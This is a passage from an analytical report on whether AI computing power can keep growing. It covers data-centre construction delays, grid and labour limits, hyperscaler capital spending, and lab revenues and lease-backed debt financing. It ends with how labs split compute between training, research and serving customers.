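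Rystad Energy expects these pauses to have a modest effect because about half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or roofed, and only 16% of the planned capacity it expects to open still needs approval. A new permit pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW. Extending it by a year would delay more than 10 GW, most of which would still open by the end of 2030.

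*As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) reports that voters in ten states backed restrictions on data centres in the November elections. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) cites a calculation by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk after the elections. But Rystad expects developers to miss well over half of their plans whatever politicians do.

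New rules on who pays for the grid may matter for longer than the pauses. From January, Virginia will require large users to commit to 14 years of payments and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. A one-gigawatt site could need $1.5 billion in collateral, roughly 5% of the cost of building and equipping a site like New Carlisle. A company such as Amazon can afford that, but a speculator with an option on farmland probably can't.

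### How many of the 2026 projects slipped?

In early 2026, the energy research firm Sightline Climate (2026) forecast that 30% to 50% of the large data-centre capacity due that year would not open by the end of December. The forecast covered about 140 projects worldwide, totalling at least 16 GW. Several news outlets presented it as a finding about the United States, as in Sims's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that a firm called Currence published the same percentages and project counts in July, so Currence's report does not add independent evidence.

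Sightline's underlying data seemed to imply even more delays than the forecast. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 of the 16 GW showed no sign of construction in February. Typical sites take 12 to 18 months to build, so if none of those sites had started, 69% of the capacity would have opened late. The lower forecast makes sense only if some sites were further along than the records showed or if developers could build unusually fast. Delays were also common the year before. Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% ran late and another 10% quietly changed their opening dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026).

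Two other firms checked American sites during the year. In April, SynMax, which analyses satellite images, estimated that about 40% of projects due in 2026 were at risk of opening more than three months late, according to *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (Tom's Hardware). In June, the investment bank Jefferies found that only half of the capacity planned for 2026 was under construction, according to *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД, которые должны заработать* (ServerNews, 2026).

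Knuhtsen and colleagues disagree that the build-out is failing. They argue that Sightline's count includes many projects that inexperienced developers announced early and that no careful forecaster expected to open in 2026. One developer said the first 300 MW of a 5 GW campus would open that year, but satellite images show no construction. The count also leaves out many real projects, since the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than Sightline's 5 GW. Over the six months to June, SemiAnalysis changed its year-end forecast for hyperscalers' own North American sites by about 1%, and its forecast for rented capacity by less than 5%.

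SemiAnalysis has an interest in defending its own data, and a stable forecast is not the same as a finished building. A full count for 2026 will also have to wait until the year is over. Still, market data suggest that the industry grew quickly despite the delays:

- CBRE, a property firm, reported that construction in North America's main markets fell from 6.4 GW to 6 GW during 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026). In the first half of 2026 construction reached a record, and only 1.4% of capacity stood vacant, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*.
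- DatacenterHawk, a consultancy, put rented capacity worldwide at 77 GW by the third quarter of 2026, up from 51 GW in 2025, as InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026) reports. This total includes leases on unfinished buildings, so it is better evidence of demand than of completed construction. The capacity that hyperscalers developed for themselves rose from 30 GW to 39 GW.

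The two sides partly measure different things. Developers can open more capacity than ever even if a large share of announced projects miss their dates, and the amount opened matters more for the growth of AI than the number of projects finished on time. But not all delays come from speculative projects. Rystad removes most of those projects from its forecast and still expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the remaining 2027 and 2028 capacity past its planned year.

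Some of the late sites belong to leading AI companies. Longport's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment* cites a Financial Times report that, in April, Abilene was the only one of OpenAI's main Texas sites on course to finish in 2026. Satellite images showed work on only one building in Milam County, where OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had said a 1.2 GW campus was taking shape.

### Electricians and pipefitters

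Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, says American construction needs 349,000 more workers in 2026 to keep up with demand. The number covers all kinds of building, and contractors have an interest in publicizing shortages. But Turner & Townsend's survey also found that only slightly more than a quarter of respondents thought their contractors had enough capacity for the work already planned.

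Data centres compete for these workers mainly by paying more. Townhall's *Critics Said AI Data Centers Don't Create Enough Jobs* (2026) relays a CNBC report from Abilene, near one of OpenAI's sites. A local master electrician said data centres paid at least three times what he could, and that he knew of a company that had lost 42 workers in one day. Homebuilders in the town now take longer and charge more. Data centres can therefore get crews even during a national shortage, just as AI companies can outbid other users for memory.

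Higher wages add little to the cost of AI computing. Building a large data centre in the United States cost 13% more in 2026 than a year earlier, and Turner & Townsend gives a typical price in Dallas of $10.51 per watt, excluding most of the cost of the computers. At that price, the increase is about $1.2 billion per gigawatt, or 4% of the full cost of a site like New Carlisle. Wages account for only part of the increase, which also includes overtime and other costs of hurried schedules.

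A shortage of trained workers takes longer to fix than a shortage of money. An electrician's apprenticeship in the United States usually lasts four or five years, so people who start in late 2026 will qualify around 2031, though they can do useful work before then. Meta and Associated Builders and Contractors are setting up a $115 million academy that will pay trainees to learn on data-centre sites, according to Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals*. Developers can also bring in workers from other states and house them near the site, as some have in Abilene. Prefabrication moves part of the work to factories, where assembly needs fewer skilled people.

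It is hard to tell how often a shortage of workers has delayed a site. Industry executives blame a lack of electricians and pipefitters for late projects, according to Random Chaos' *Satellite imagery shows 40% of US AI data centers will miss 2026*, a summary of an Ars Technica report. But after SynMax published its estimates, OpenAI said its construction was proceeding as planned, and Oracle said every data centre it was developing for OpenAI was on schedule. The delays that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe in detail had other stated causes, such as late equipment, bad weather and missing permits. A shortage of workers may have contributed to the slow installation in New Jersey, but their account does not establish this.

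### What money can buy

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so developers can afford to pay far more than the normal price to get it quickly. Each month of delay at a finished one-gigawatt site costs more than a year's electricity. Paying double for power over five years would add about $3 billion, which is worth it if the site opens five months earlier, even before counting what the computing power could earn.

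Developers have several ways to turn that money into power. They can install gas turbines, gas engines or fuel cells beside the data centre, or buy land that already has a grid connection. They can also pay a utility to expand, as Meta does in Louisiana by covering the full cost of dedicated power plants. Oracle is supplying batteries to the utility DTE to support Oracle's own demand. A developer may also get connected sooner by accepting interruptible service, which lets the utility reduce the site's supply when the grid is under strain. AI training can tolerate interruptions better than most industries can, because a developer can save a run's progress and resume later. A company that splits training among several sites can choose places with spare power instead of waiting for a single huge connection.

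These methods are already common. Projects with on-site power, with or without a grid connection, account for fewer than 10% of the facilities that Currence tracks but nearly half of their capacity. Some developers get around the transformer shortage by buying from Chinese manufacturers, and others order equipment before they finish designing the building.

Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI in New Mexico, shows where this approach can fail. Its developers planned to avoid the grid with two gas-fired power systems. They applied for each as a minor source of pollution, a category limited to 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the state found that one could emit up to 521 tons and the other 388. The developers also had not secured the turbines. In April 2026, Oracle replaced the planned turbines with fuel cells, which emit much less but still need gas from a new pipeline. The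 state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators ordered a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for the first power from 2027 to 2029. The Week reports that by October Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, a legal step to protect itself from the cost of delay or cancellation.

Oracle needed permission to build the pipeline and had no other route for the gas, so paying more would not have been enough. Developers with sites in several states can switch to another site, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say leading companies routinely hold spare land for this purpose. But moving does not recover the lost time, and the new site relies on the same turbine makers.

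Even where paying more gets a buyer equipment sooner, it may only make other buyers wait longer. Buyers of on-site power equipment now commonly pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold their place in the manufacturer's queue, which excludes companies with less capital. The richest AI developers can keep growing this way, but their purchases do not increase the number of turbines available next year. Total supply grows only when manufacturers respond to high prices by building more factories, and they may hesitate if they expect the boom to end before those factories open.

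### Do larger projects slow growth down?

Edelman and Ho argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that lead times would slow the growth of computing power even if investors had enough money. Small amounts of computing power are available almost at once, but increasingly large amounts require new buildings, then new power plants as well, and finally new chip factories.

| Investment in computing power | Main requirement | Lead time |
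|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

The second part of the argument concerns uncertainty. Nobody knows how much a model trained with a thousand times more compute would earn, so investors prefer to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see the results before paying for the next stage. Longer lead times mean that they have to wait longer for those results. If each stage is tenfold and investors always wait, the growth rate depends on the length of a stage:

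```
growth per year = 10^(1 / years per stage)

2 years per stage:  3.2× a year
3 years per stage:  2.2× a year
5 years per stage:  1.6× a year
```

Long lead times slow growth mainly when companies wait for one project's results before starting a larger one. If they start a larger project every year without waiting, they can also finish a larger one every year, whether each takes one year or four. Lead times that keep getting longer would still slow them somewhat. Edelman and Ho estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI's stock of computing power, which they valued at more than $15 billion, was growing 2.2× a year, so a tenfold increase took 2.9 years. An extra year would make it 3.9 years and reduce growth to 1.8× a year. Starting from mid-2025, OpenAI would then reach a trillion dollars' worth of computing power in 2032 instead of 2030. Edelman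 and Ho's own estimate was around 2035, which requires further delays to accumulate from one stage to the next.

Edelman and Ho also acknowledged several ways they could be wrong. Better forecasts of what models will earn would let investors commit sooner. Developers can start on permits before they have funding, and xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days. They thought the extra delay per tenfold increase might be as little as four months. They pointed out that training runs could keep growing for another year or two if labs took computing power from other uses.

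So far, large sites have grown faster than this argument implies. According to Epoch AI, the largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and Epoch expected Colossus 2 to have about 14 times as many in July 2026. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less. Edelman and Ho cited Meta's Hyperion as an example of a long project, expected to finish in late 2029 or 2030, but it is now due to be the largest site by January 2028. Compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is also growing faster than the 2.2× a year that Edelman and Ho took as their starting point.

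These construction times make building look somewhat easier than it is. Epoch AI starts counting when construction begins, which leaves out much of the time spent on land, permits and power, and it records the earliest date a site probably reached each level of power. The record holders are also the projects that went well, and a list of completed sites will not include Project Jupiter, which was supposed to be among the largest.

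Building new chip factories is the slowest stage in the table, but hardly any of the new computing power has depended on a factory planned after the AI boom began. That will change once AI chips fill most of the existing advanced production lines.

The planned expansion of OpenAI's site in Abilene shows the difficulty of committing early. OpenAI and Oracle had been discussing expanding the site from 1.2 GW to 2 GW since mid-2025. According to Sightline Climate, they gave up in early 2026 because they could not agree on financing and OpenAI kept changing its forecasts of its computing needs. Crusoe, the site's developer, lost its expected tenant for the expansion, but Meta expressed interest almost immediately.

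## Can the spending keep growing?

OpenAI and Oracle gave up the Abilene expansion partly because they could not agree on financing, and such disagreements matter more as the sums grow. Each dollar buys about 30% more computing power every year, so once the leading labs can no longer take chips from other users, keeping up fourfold yearly growth would mean roughly tripling the industry's spending:

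```
growth in spending = 4 / 1.3 ≈ 3.1× a year
```

AI capital expenditure may reach roughly $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI equates with about 3% of American output and almost 1% of world output. If spending then grew 3.1× a year, it would rise as follows.

| Year | Spending | Compared with US output | Compared with world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | 3% | 1% |
| 2028 | $3.1 trillion | 9% | 3% |
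| 2029 | $9.5 trillion | 28% | 9% |
| 2030 | $29 trillion | 87% | 29% |

These percentages keep output at its 2026 size. If the American economy grew by 5% a year in money terms, the last figure would still be over 70%. Nobody will spend that much unless AI has already made the economy far larger, so on present trends fourfold growth would have to end around 2028 or 2029. Slower growth costs much less:

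| Yearly growth in computing power bought | Yearly growth in spending | Spending in 2030 | Compared with US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.3× | $12 trillion | 37% |
| 2.5× | 1.9× | $7 trillion | 21% |
| 2.2× | 1.7× | $4.9 trillion | 15% |
| 1.3× | none | $1 trillion | 3% |

Even the recent 70% growth in capital expenditure (third row) would be hard to sustain until 2030. For comparison, American investment in data centres, computers and networks was 1.4% of output in the first quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI describes as a doubling since the AI boom began.

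### What the largest companies spend

Much of the money comes from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, who tracks their plans for the year:

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
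| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In July, Microsoft planned to spend $175 billion. It later lowered the figure because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, so the cut is not evidence of a shortage of money.

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google's owner, Alphabet, expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending is likely to reach a trillion dollars. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The two dollar forecasts imply growth of 37% to 59% from a base of about $730 billion, which would be slower than in recent years and far below the roughly 210% that fourfold growth in computing power requires.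 But forecasts have been far too low before. The average Wall Street forecast for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

Until recently these companies could pay for everything from their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests any of it. Epoch AI found that the combined operating cash flow of the four companies and Oracle had grown by about 23% a year since 2023, while their cash spending on property and equipment had grown by 70%. If those trends continue, spending will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. That date could shift by about a quarter either way, depending on which quarters are used to fit the trends and how seasonal swings are handled.

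If both trends continued after the crossover, the companies would soon depend heavily on outside money. Setting both amounts to 100 at the crossover gives

| Years after the crossover | Capital expenditure | Operating cash flow | Gap | Gap as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 170 | 123 | 47 | 28% |
| 2 | 289 | 151 | 138 | 48% |
| 3 | 491 | 186 | 305 | 62% |

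Epoch AI's trends implied that Alphabet would reach this point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but Fitzgerald reports that both, along with Amazon, already had negative free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's deficit of $9.1 billion overstates the trend because it included a European fine and a bill for chips the company plans to resell. Over the previous twelve months, the four companies together still had $62 billion left after their investments, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

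They have filled the gap by borrowing and selling shares. LaC News24 reports that the five hyperscalers issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Meta aims to raise up to $95 billion the same way.

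All five companies remain profitable, but profit is a poor measure of how much the spending strains their finances. A company pays for a server at once but subtracts the cost from its profits over the server's expected life, which Alphabet generally puts at six years. If it spends $60 billion on servers, its cash falls by $60 billion, but its profit falls by only $10 billion a year. The 2026 purchases will therefore reduce profits into the early 2030s, whether or not the servers bring in revenue.

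### What the labs earn and what they have promised to pay

The labs' customers ultimately have to pay for much of this equipment. In Epoch AI's cost model, the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site is a little over a fifth of the price of building and equipping it. At that rate, a trillion dollars of new capacity needs more than $200 billion of revenue a year to cover its costs, although some of that can come from advertising and ordinary cloud services.

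Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before its first sale of shares to the public (an initial public offering, or IPO). The yearly figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and the third-quarter figures from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The 2026 figures are interim results, which companies usually publish without a full audit.

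| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about $17 billion | $0.57 billion |

Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its computing costs. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 55% of its revenue, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Growth slowed in the third quarter, but revenue still rose by nearly half in three months. The third-quarter loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge. Anthropic also had to buy $5 billion of short-term computing capacity at high prices, because it books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and demand exceeded what it had booked.

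Figures for OpenAI are less reliable. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), a source told Reuters in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $50 billion and that the company expected $70 billion by the end of 2026. Axios had already reported nearly $70 billion in September. Both figures are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That would take most or all of its revenue.

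Anthropic has promised to pay $900.9 billion by 2045, nearly all of it for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If the larger sum includes the first year's payments, the remaining $381 billion averages about $117 billion a year, about 1.7 times the first year's amount. Such contracts would support one more large expansion but not threefold growth every year. Anthropic expects to sign more contracts, and it plans to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips, which the total leaves out because the amount is not fixed. It may also end up paying less, because some of the commitments are conditional.

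### Borrowing against a lease

A lab can expand far beyond its own means if investors will lend against its promise to pay rent. When Anthropic announced $50 billion of American computing infrastructure in November 2025, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, in two parts:

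| | Chips | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Amount financed | over 1 GW of Google's AI chips, called TPUs | 1.43 GW at five sites |
| Debt | $34.5 billion | about $15.2 billion |
| Lenders | funds managed by Apollo, with Blackstone and global banks | institutional investors |
| Borrower and owner | AI XPV Platform, a company created for this deal | a separate company for each site |
| Tenant | Anthropic, for five years | Fluidstack, a cloud company that Anthropic pays |
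| Guarantor | Broadcom, which produces the chips for Google | Google |
| Collateral | the racks of chips | the buildings |

AI XPV Platform borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the lenders. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the equipment already delivered backs most of AI XPV Platform's debt at any time. The lenders should pay out about $24 billion by summer 2027. Anthropic doesn't need $35 billion in cash, but it has to keep paying the rent.

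The data centres are riskier at the start, because the lenders pay for buildings that do not yet exist. At Lake Mariner, the second-largest of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish construction. Google's guarantee takes effect only when Fluidstack's lease begins, so the lenders can be left without rent if long lead times for power and equipment delay the project. They lent $3.2 billion there at 7.75% interest.

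The chip debt has three classes, or tranches, which differ in interest and in who gets repaid first:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Repayment after a default | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | after A1 and A2 | no |

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while the full $34.5 billion was outstanding, and the racks sold for $15 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders, who would be owed $30 billion, would receive all of the proceeds. Broadcom would pay them the remaining $15 billion, well within its $29 billion liability limit, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks instead sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion.

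Investors want 2.75 percentage points more on B than on A2 because B lenders rely on Anthropic and the resale value of its chips, and because they are repaid last. Since part of the difference compensates for being repaid last, it is an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, as Hutcheson notes. On $24 billion, the difference amounts to $660 million a year, which is small beside Anthropic's revenue. This suggests that the company could afford to borrow without a guarantor if lenders would supply the whole amount at 8.5%. The deal does not show that they would, since the B lenders provided only 13% of the money.

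Hutcheson concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing power. Investors arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026, so the company should now be able to borrow more. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone plan to use the same structure for more than 20 GW of equipment by the end of 2028. At the first deal's price, that would require up to $690 billion.

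A second deal in October 2026 supports his view, because lenders agreed to finance nearly twice as much as in the first deal a few months earlier, with weaker protection. Four financial firms, including Bank of America and Blackstone, agreed to finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). Broadcom's guarantee covers 72.5% of the outstanding amount, minus whatever the equipment sells for, compared with 87% of the debt in the first deal. If Anthropic defaulted owing $60 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion.

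### Signs of strain

Companies with weaker finances have had more trouble. CoreWeave buys AI chips with borrowed money and rents them to labs and other businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion, but it paid $846 million in interest, about four times its operating income of $207 million (CoreWeave, 2026). It expected to pay $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in interest the following quarter (RTTNews, *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss*, 2026).

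CoreWeave owes about $47 billion and pays roughly 7% a year in interest. Jim Chanos, an investor who profits when share prices fall, estimates that it earns only 2% to 3% a year on its invested capital before tax. If he is right, each additional dollar it borrows loses money at current prices. But part of the debt pays for equipment that isn't yet earning rent, and prices are rising. CoreWeave raised its own prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026).

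CoreWeave's shares fell by about 42% in the month before it announced its third-quarter results on 10 November, then recovered by nearly 20% the next morning. Its finance chief ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current interest rates, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). CoreWeave expects customers' prepayments and partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its 2027 spending instead. Shares in IREN, a smaller competitor, also fell by 42% in a month, after its net debt rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion, according to Fakti.bg.

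Investors have become warier of the largest companies too. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion in market value on 29 October, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), even though Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year. One reason was slower growth in older businesses, such as search advertising and online shopping, which supply most of the cash for AI. Google's AI summaries seem to be taking business from its search advertising. If this continues, operating cash flow may grow more slowly than the 23% a year that Epoch AI measured, and the gap would open faster than in the table above.

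Some in the industry already say capital is the scarce input. *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored article in The Information, estimates that the data centres needed by 2030 could cost nearly $7 trillion. The article is weak evidence that capital is scarce, because the executives it quotes work for CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, cloud companies that need to borrow. They also partly disagree with the headline. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins says capital markets will always finance construction for customers with good credit, and Lambda's finance chief thinks timing can be the bigger difficulty, because demand appears faster than anyone can build.

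Anthropic's IPO is better evidence that capital is still available. On 19 November, after weeks of falling technology shares, it completed the largest IPO ever, raising more than $107 billion in total at a price above the planned range, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors bought the shares even though they had become more cautious about the company's value, which some estimates had cut from $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after a sharp market fall on 5 November. Raising money had become harder and more expensive for heavily indebted cloud companies, but the strongest labs could raise more than ever.

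### Suppliers that finance their own customers

Companies that profit when Anthropic buys chips supplied about a quarter of the money from its share sale. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Google now owns 13.7% of Anthropic, sells it chips and guarantees the rent on its data centres.

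Broadcom goes furthest in supporting a customer. Besides guaranteeing the two chip leases, it agreed in March 2026 to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, debt that the holder can exchange for shares, to cover lease payments. Broadcom can thus record sales of chips to a leasing company, guarantee the lease, and lend Anthropic the money for the rent. Nvidia also supports its customers. Fakti.bg reports one estimate that young AI companies backed by Nvidia could provide about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue in 2027.

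Such arrangements can be sound. The chips exist and do useful work, and Anthropic's customers paid it about $17 billion in the third quarter. A supplier may also understand the equipment and the customer better than a bank does. But a supplier's spending on shares, loans and guarantees can make demand look stronger than customers' payments alone would justify. That adds to the danger Altman described, of chipmakers counting the same orders twice.

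The guarantees are also least dependable when lenders would need them most. If demand for AI fell far enough for Anthropic to default, Broadcom would probably be losing chip sales too, and the repossessed racks would sell for little. Broadcom's maximum liability on the two deals is about $72 billion. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA pointed out that it may be especially hard to find a new tenant for TPUs, because they have fewer users than Nvidia's chips. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School warned that supplier guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system.

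### How funding could stop

Spending can slow sharply without any investor withdrawing money. In the crossover table, the hyperscalers need 47 units of outside money in the first year and 138 in the second. If investors supplied 47 units again in the second year, capital expenditure could reach only 198 instead of 289, and its growth would drop from 70% to 17%. If they supplied nothing, capital expenditure would fall by 11%. The companies could temporarily cover part of the gap from cash reserves.

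An abrupt stop would probably begin with news that made lenders doubt many borrowers at once. A large cloud company might default, and its chips might sell for less than lenders had thought they were worth. Anthropic or OpenAI might report that revenue had stopped growing, perhaps because competition had forced prices down. OpenAI has already lowered prices on its cheaper models. Bond yields could also keep rising, which would make safe bonds more attractive and AI debt more expensive.

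Each of these events would affect other companies through the contracts between them. CoreWeave has a $132.5 billion backlog of orders, but some of its customers rely on investors' money to pay their bills. If those customers cut back, CoreWeave would have less income to show its lenders, and chipmakers would lose orders. Falling share prices would make it more expensive for Alphabet or Meta to raise money by selling stock. Suppliers that had guaranteed their customers' debts would have to pay them while their own sales were falling.

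Anthropic would probably not run out of money quickly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion. Its November share sale added about $105 billion, excluding the founders' portion. Its costs other than computing ran at about $16 billion a year in the first half of 2026. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, Anthropic could cover its costs and existing commitments until around the end of 2030. If revenue fell by half, it could cover them until some time in 2029. These rough estimates assume that it would spread its payments evenly and sign no new contracts. Anthropic would therefore stop placing new orders years before it failed to pay for existing ones.

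Chips already installed would mostly keep running. Their owner cannot recover the purchase price by switching them off, and electricity is only a small part of the yearly cost. Running them makes sense as long as the rent covers electricity, staff and repairs, even if it doesn't cover the debt. After a default, lenders would take the racks and sell them or rent them to someone else. Labs that still had cash might then get computing power more cheaply than before. Unfinished data centres would fare worse, since they earn nothing and need new money to complete.

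The world's stock of computing power would still grow. The table assumes that chip sales, measured in computing power, had been growing 2.5-fold a year, that computing power per dollar keeps rising by 30% a year, and that no chips wear out.

| Spending on new chips | Growth of the stock in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level | 78% | 57% | 47% |
| Falls by half and stays there | 39% | 36% | 35% |
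| Falls by 80% and stays there | 16% | 18% | 19% |

Retiring old chips would change these figures only a little, because most chips are new after years of rapid growth. Prices might also drop in a slump, so the remaining money would buy more. Even so, if spending halved after a year like 2025, when the world's stock tripled, the stock would grow by less than 40% a year.

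## What have developers done when computing power ran short?

A lab can run short of computing power even while its supply quadruples every year, because its researchers and customers may want even more. The leading developers ran short in 2026, while investors were still willing to pay for expansion. New sites take years to build, so the labs had to choose how to use the chips they already had.

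### Three uses for the same chips

A lab divides its compute among final training runs, experiments and serving customers. A final run produces a model that the lab releases. Experiments include testing new methods on a small scale, generating synthetic data and training models that the lab never releases.

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. About $5 billion of that went to research and development, and most of the rest went to serving users. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5, took only about $500 million. Even so, a run that uses 10% of a lab's yearly research compute in 100 days occupies more than a third of its research chips during that time.

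Denain and Wu then compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

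They estimated the cost of the Chinese companies' final runs by converting the operations into chip-hours and multiplying by a rental price. On chips like the H100, a run of 10^25 FLOP at 25% utilisation takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $25 million at $2.25 an hour. Utilisation and prices are uncertain, so the final runs' shares of spending are too. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its video models. Leaving out the final runs for those models lowers it to about 12%, although that is an underestimate because the research spending on video stays in the total. MiniMax's share is consistent with the idea that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked elsewhere, but Z.ai's is not.

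Anthropic's share prospectus gives a more recent breakdown of how the company uses its computing power. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the last two rows are the article's own estimates.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8× |
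| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3× |
| Free access (at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4× |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9× |

The share for paying customers fell from 44% to 27%, even though Anthropic says customers wanted more than it could supply. Moving a tenth of the compute in the last row to paying customers would have given them about 25% more. Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides them, but these figures suggest that the limits on its customers partly reflected how much compute it kept for its own work.

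Both sides of the business have continued to grow. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, more than in the first half of the year. Researchers also use finished models to write code and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That rate can't last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year, but it shows how quickly a lab's own staff can start competing with its customers for computing power.

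### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. That September, Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI had probably reduced training compute by using a smaller model and putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

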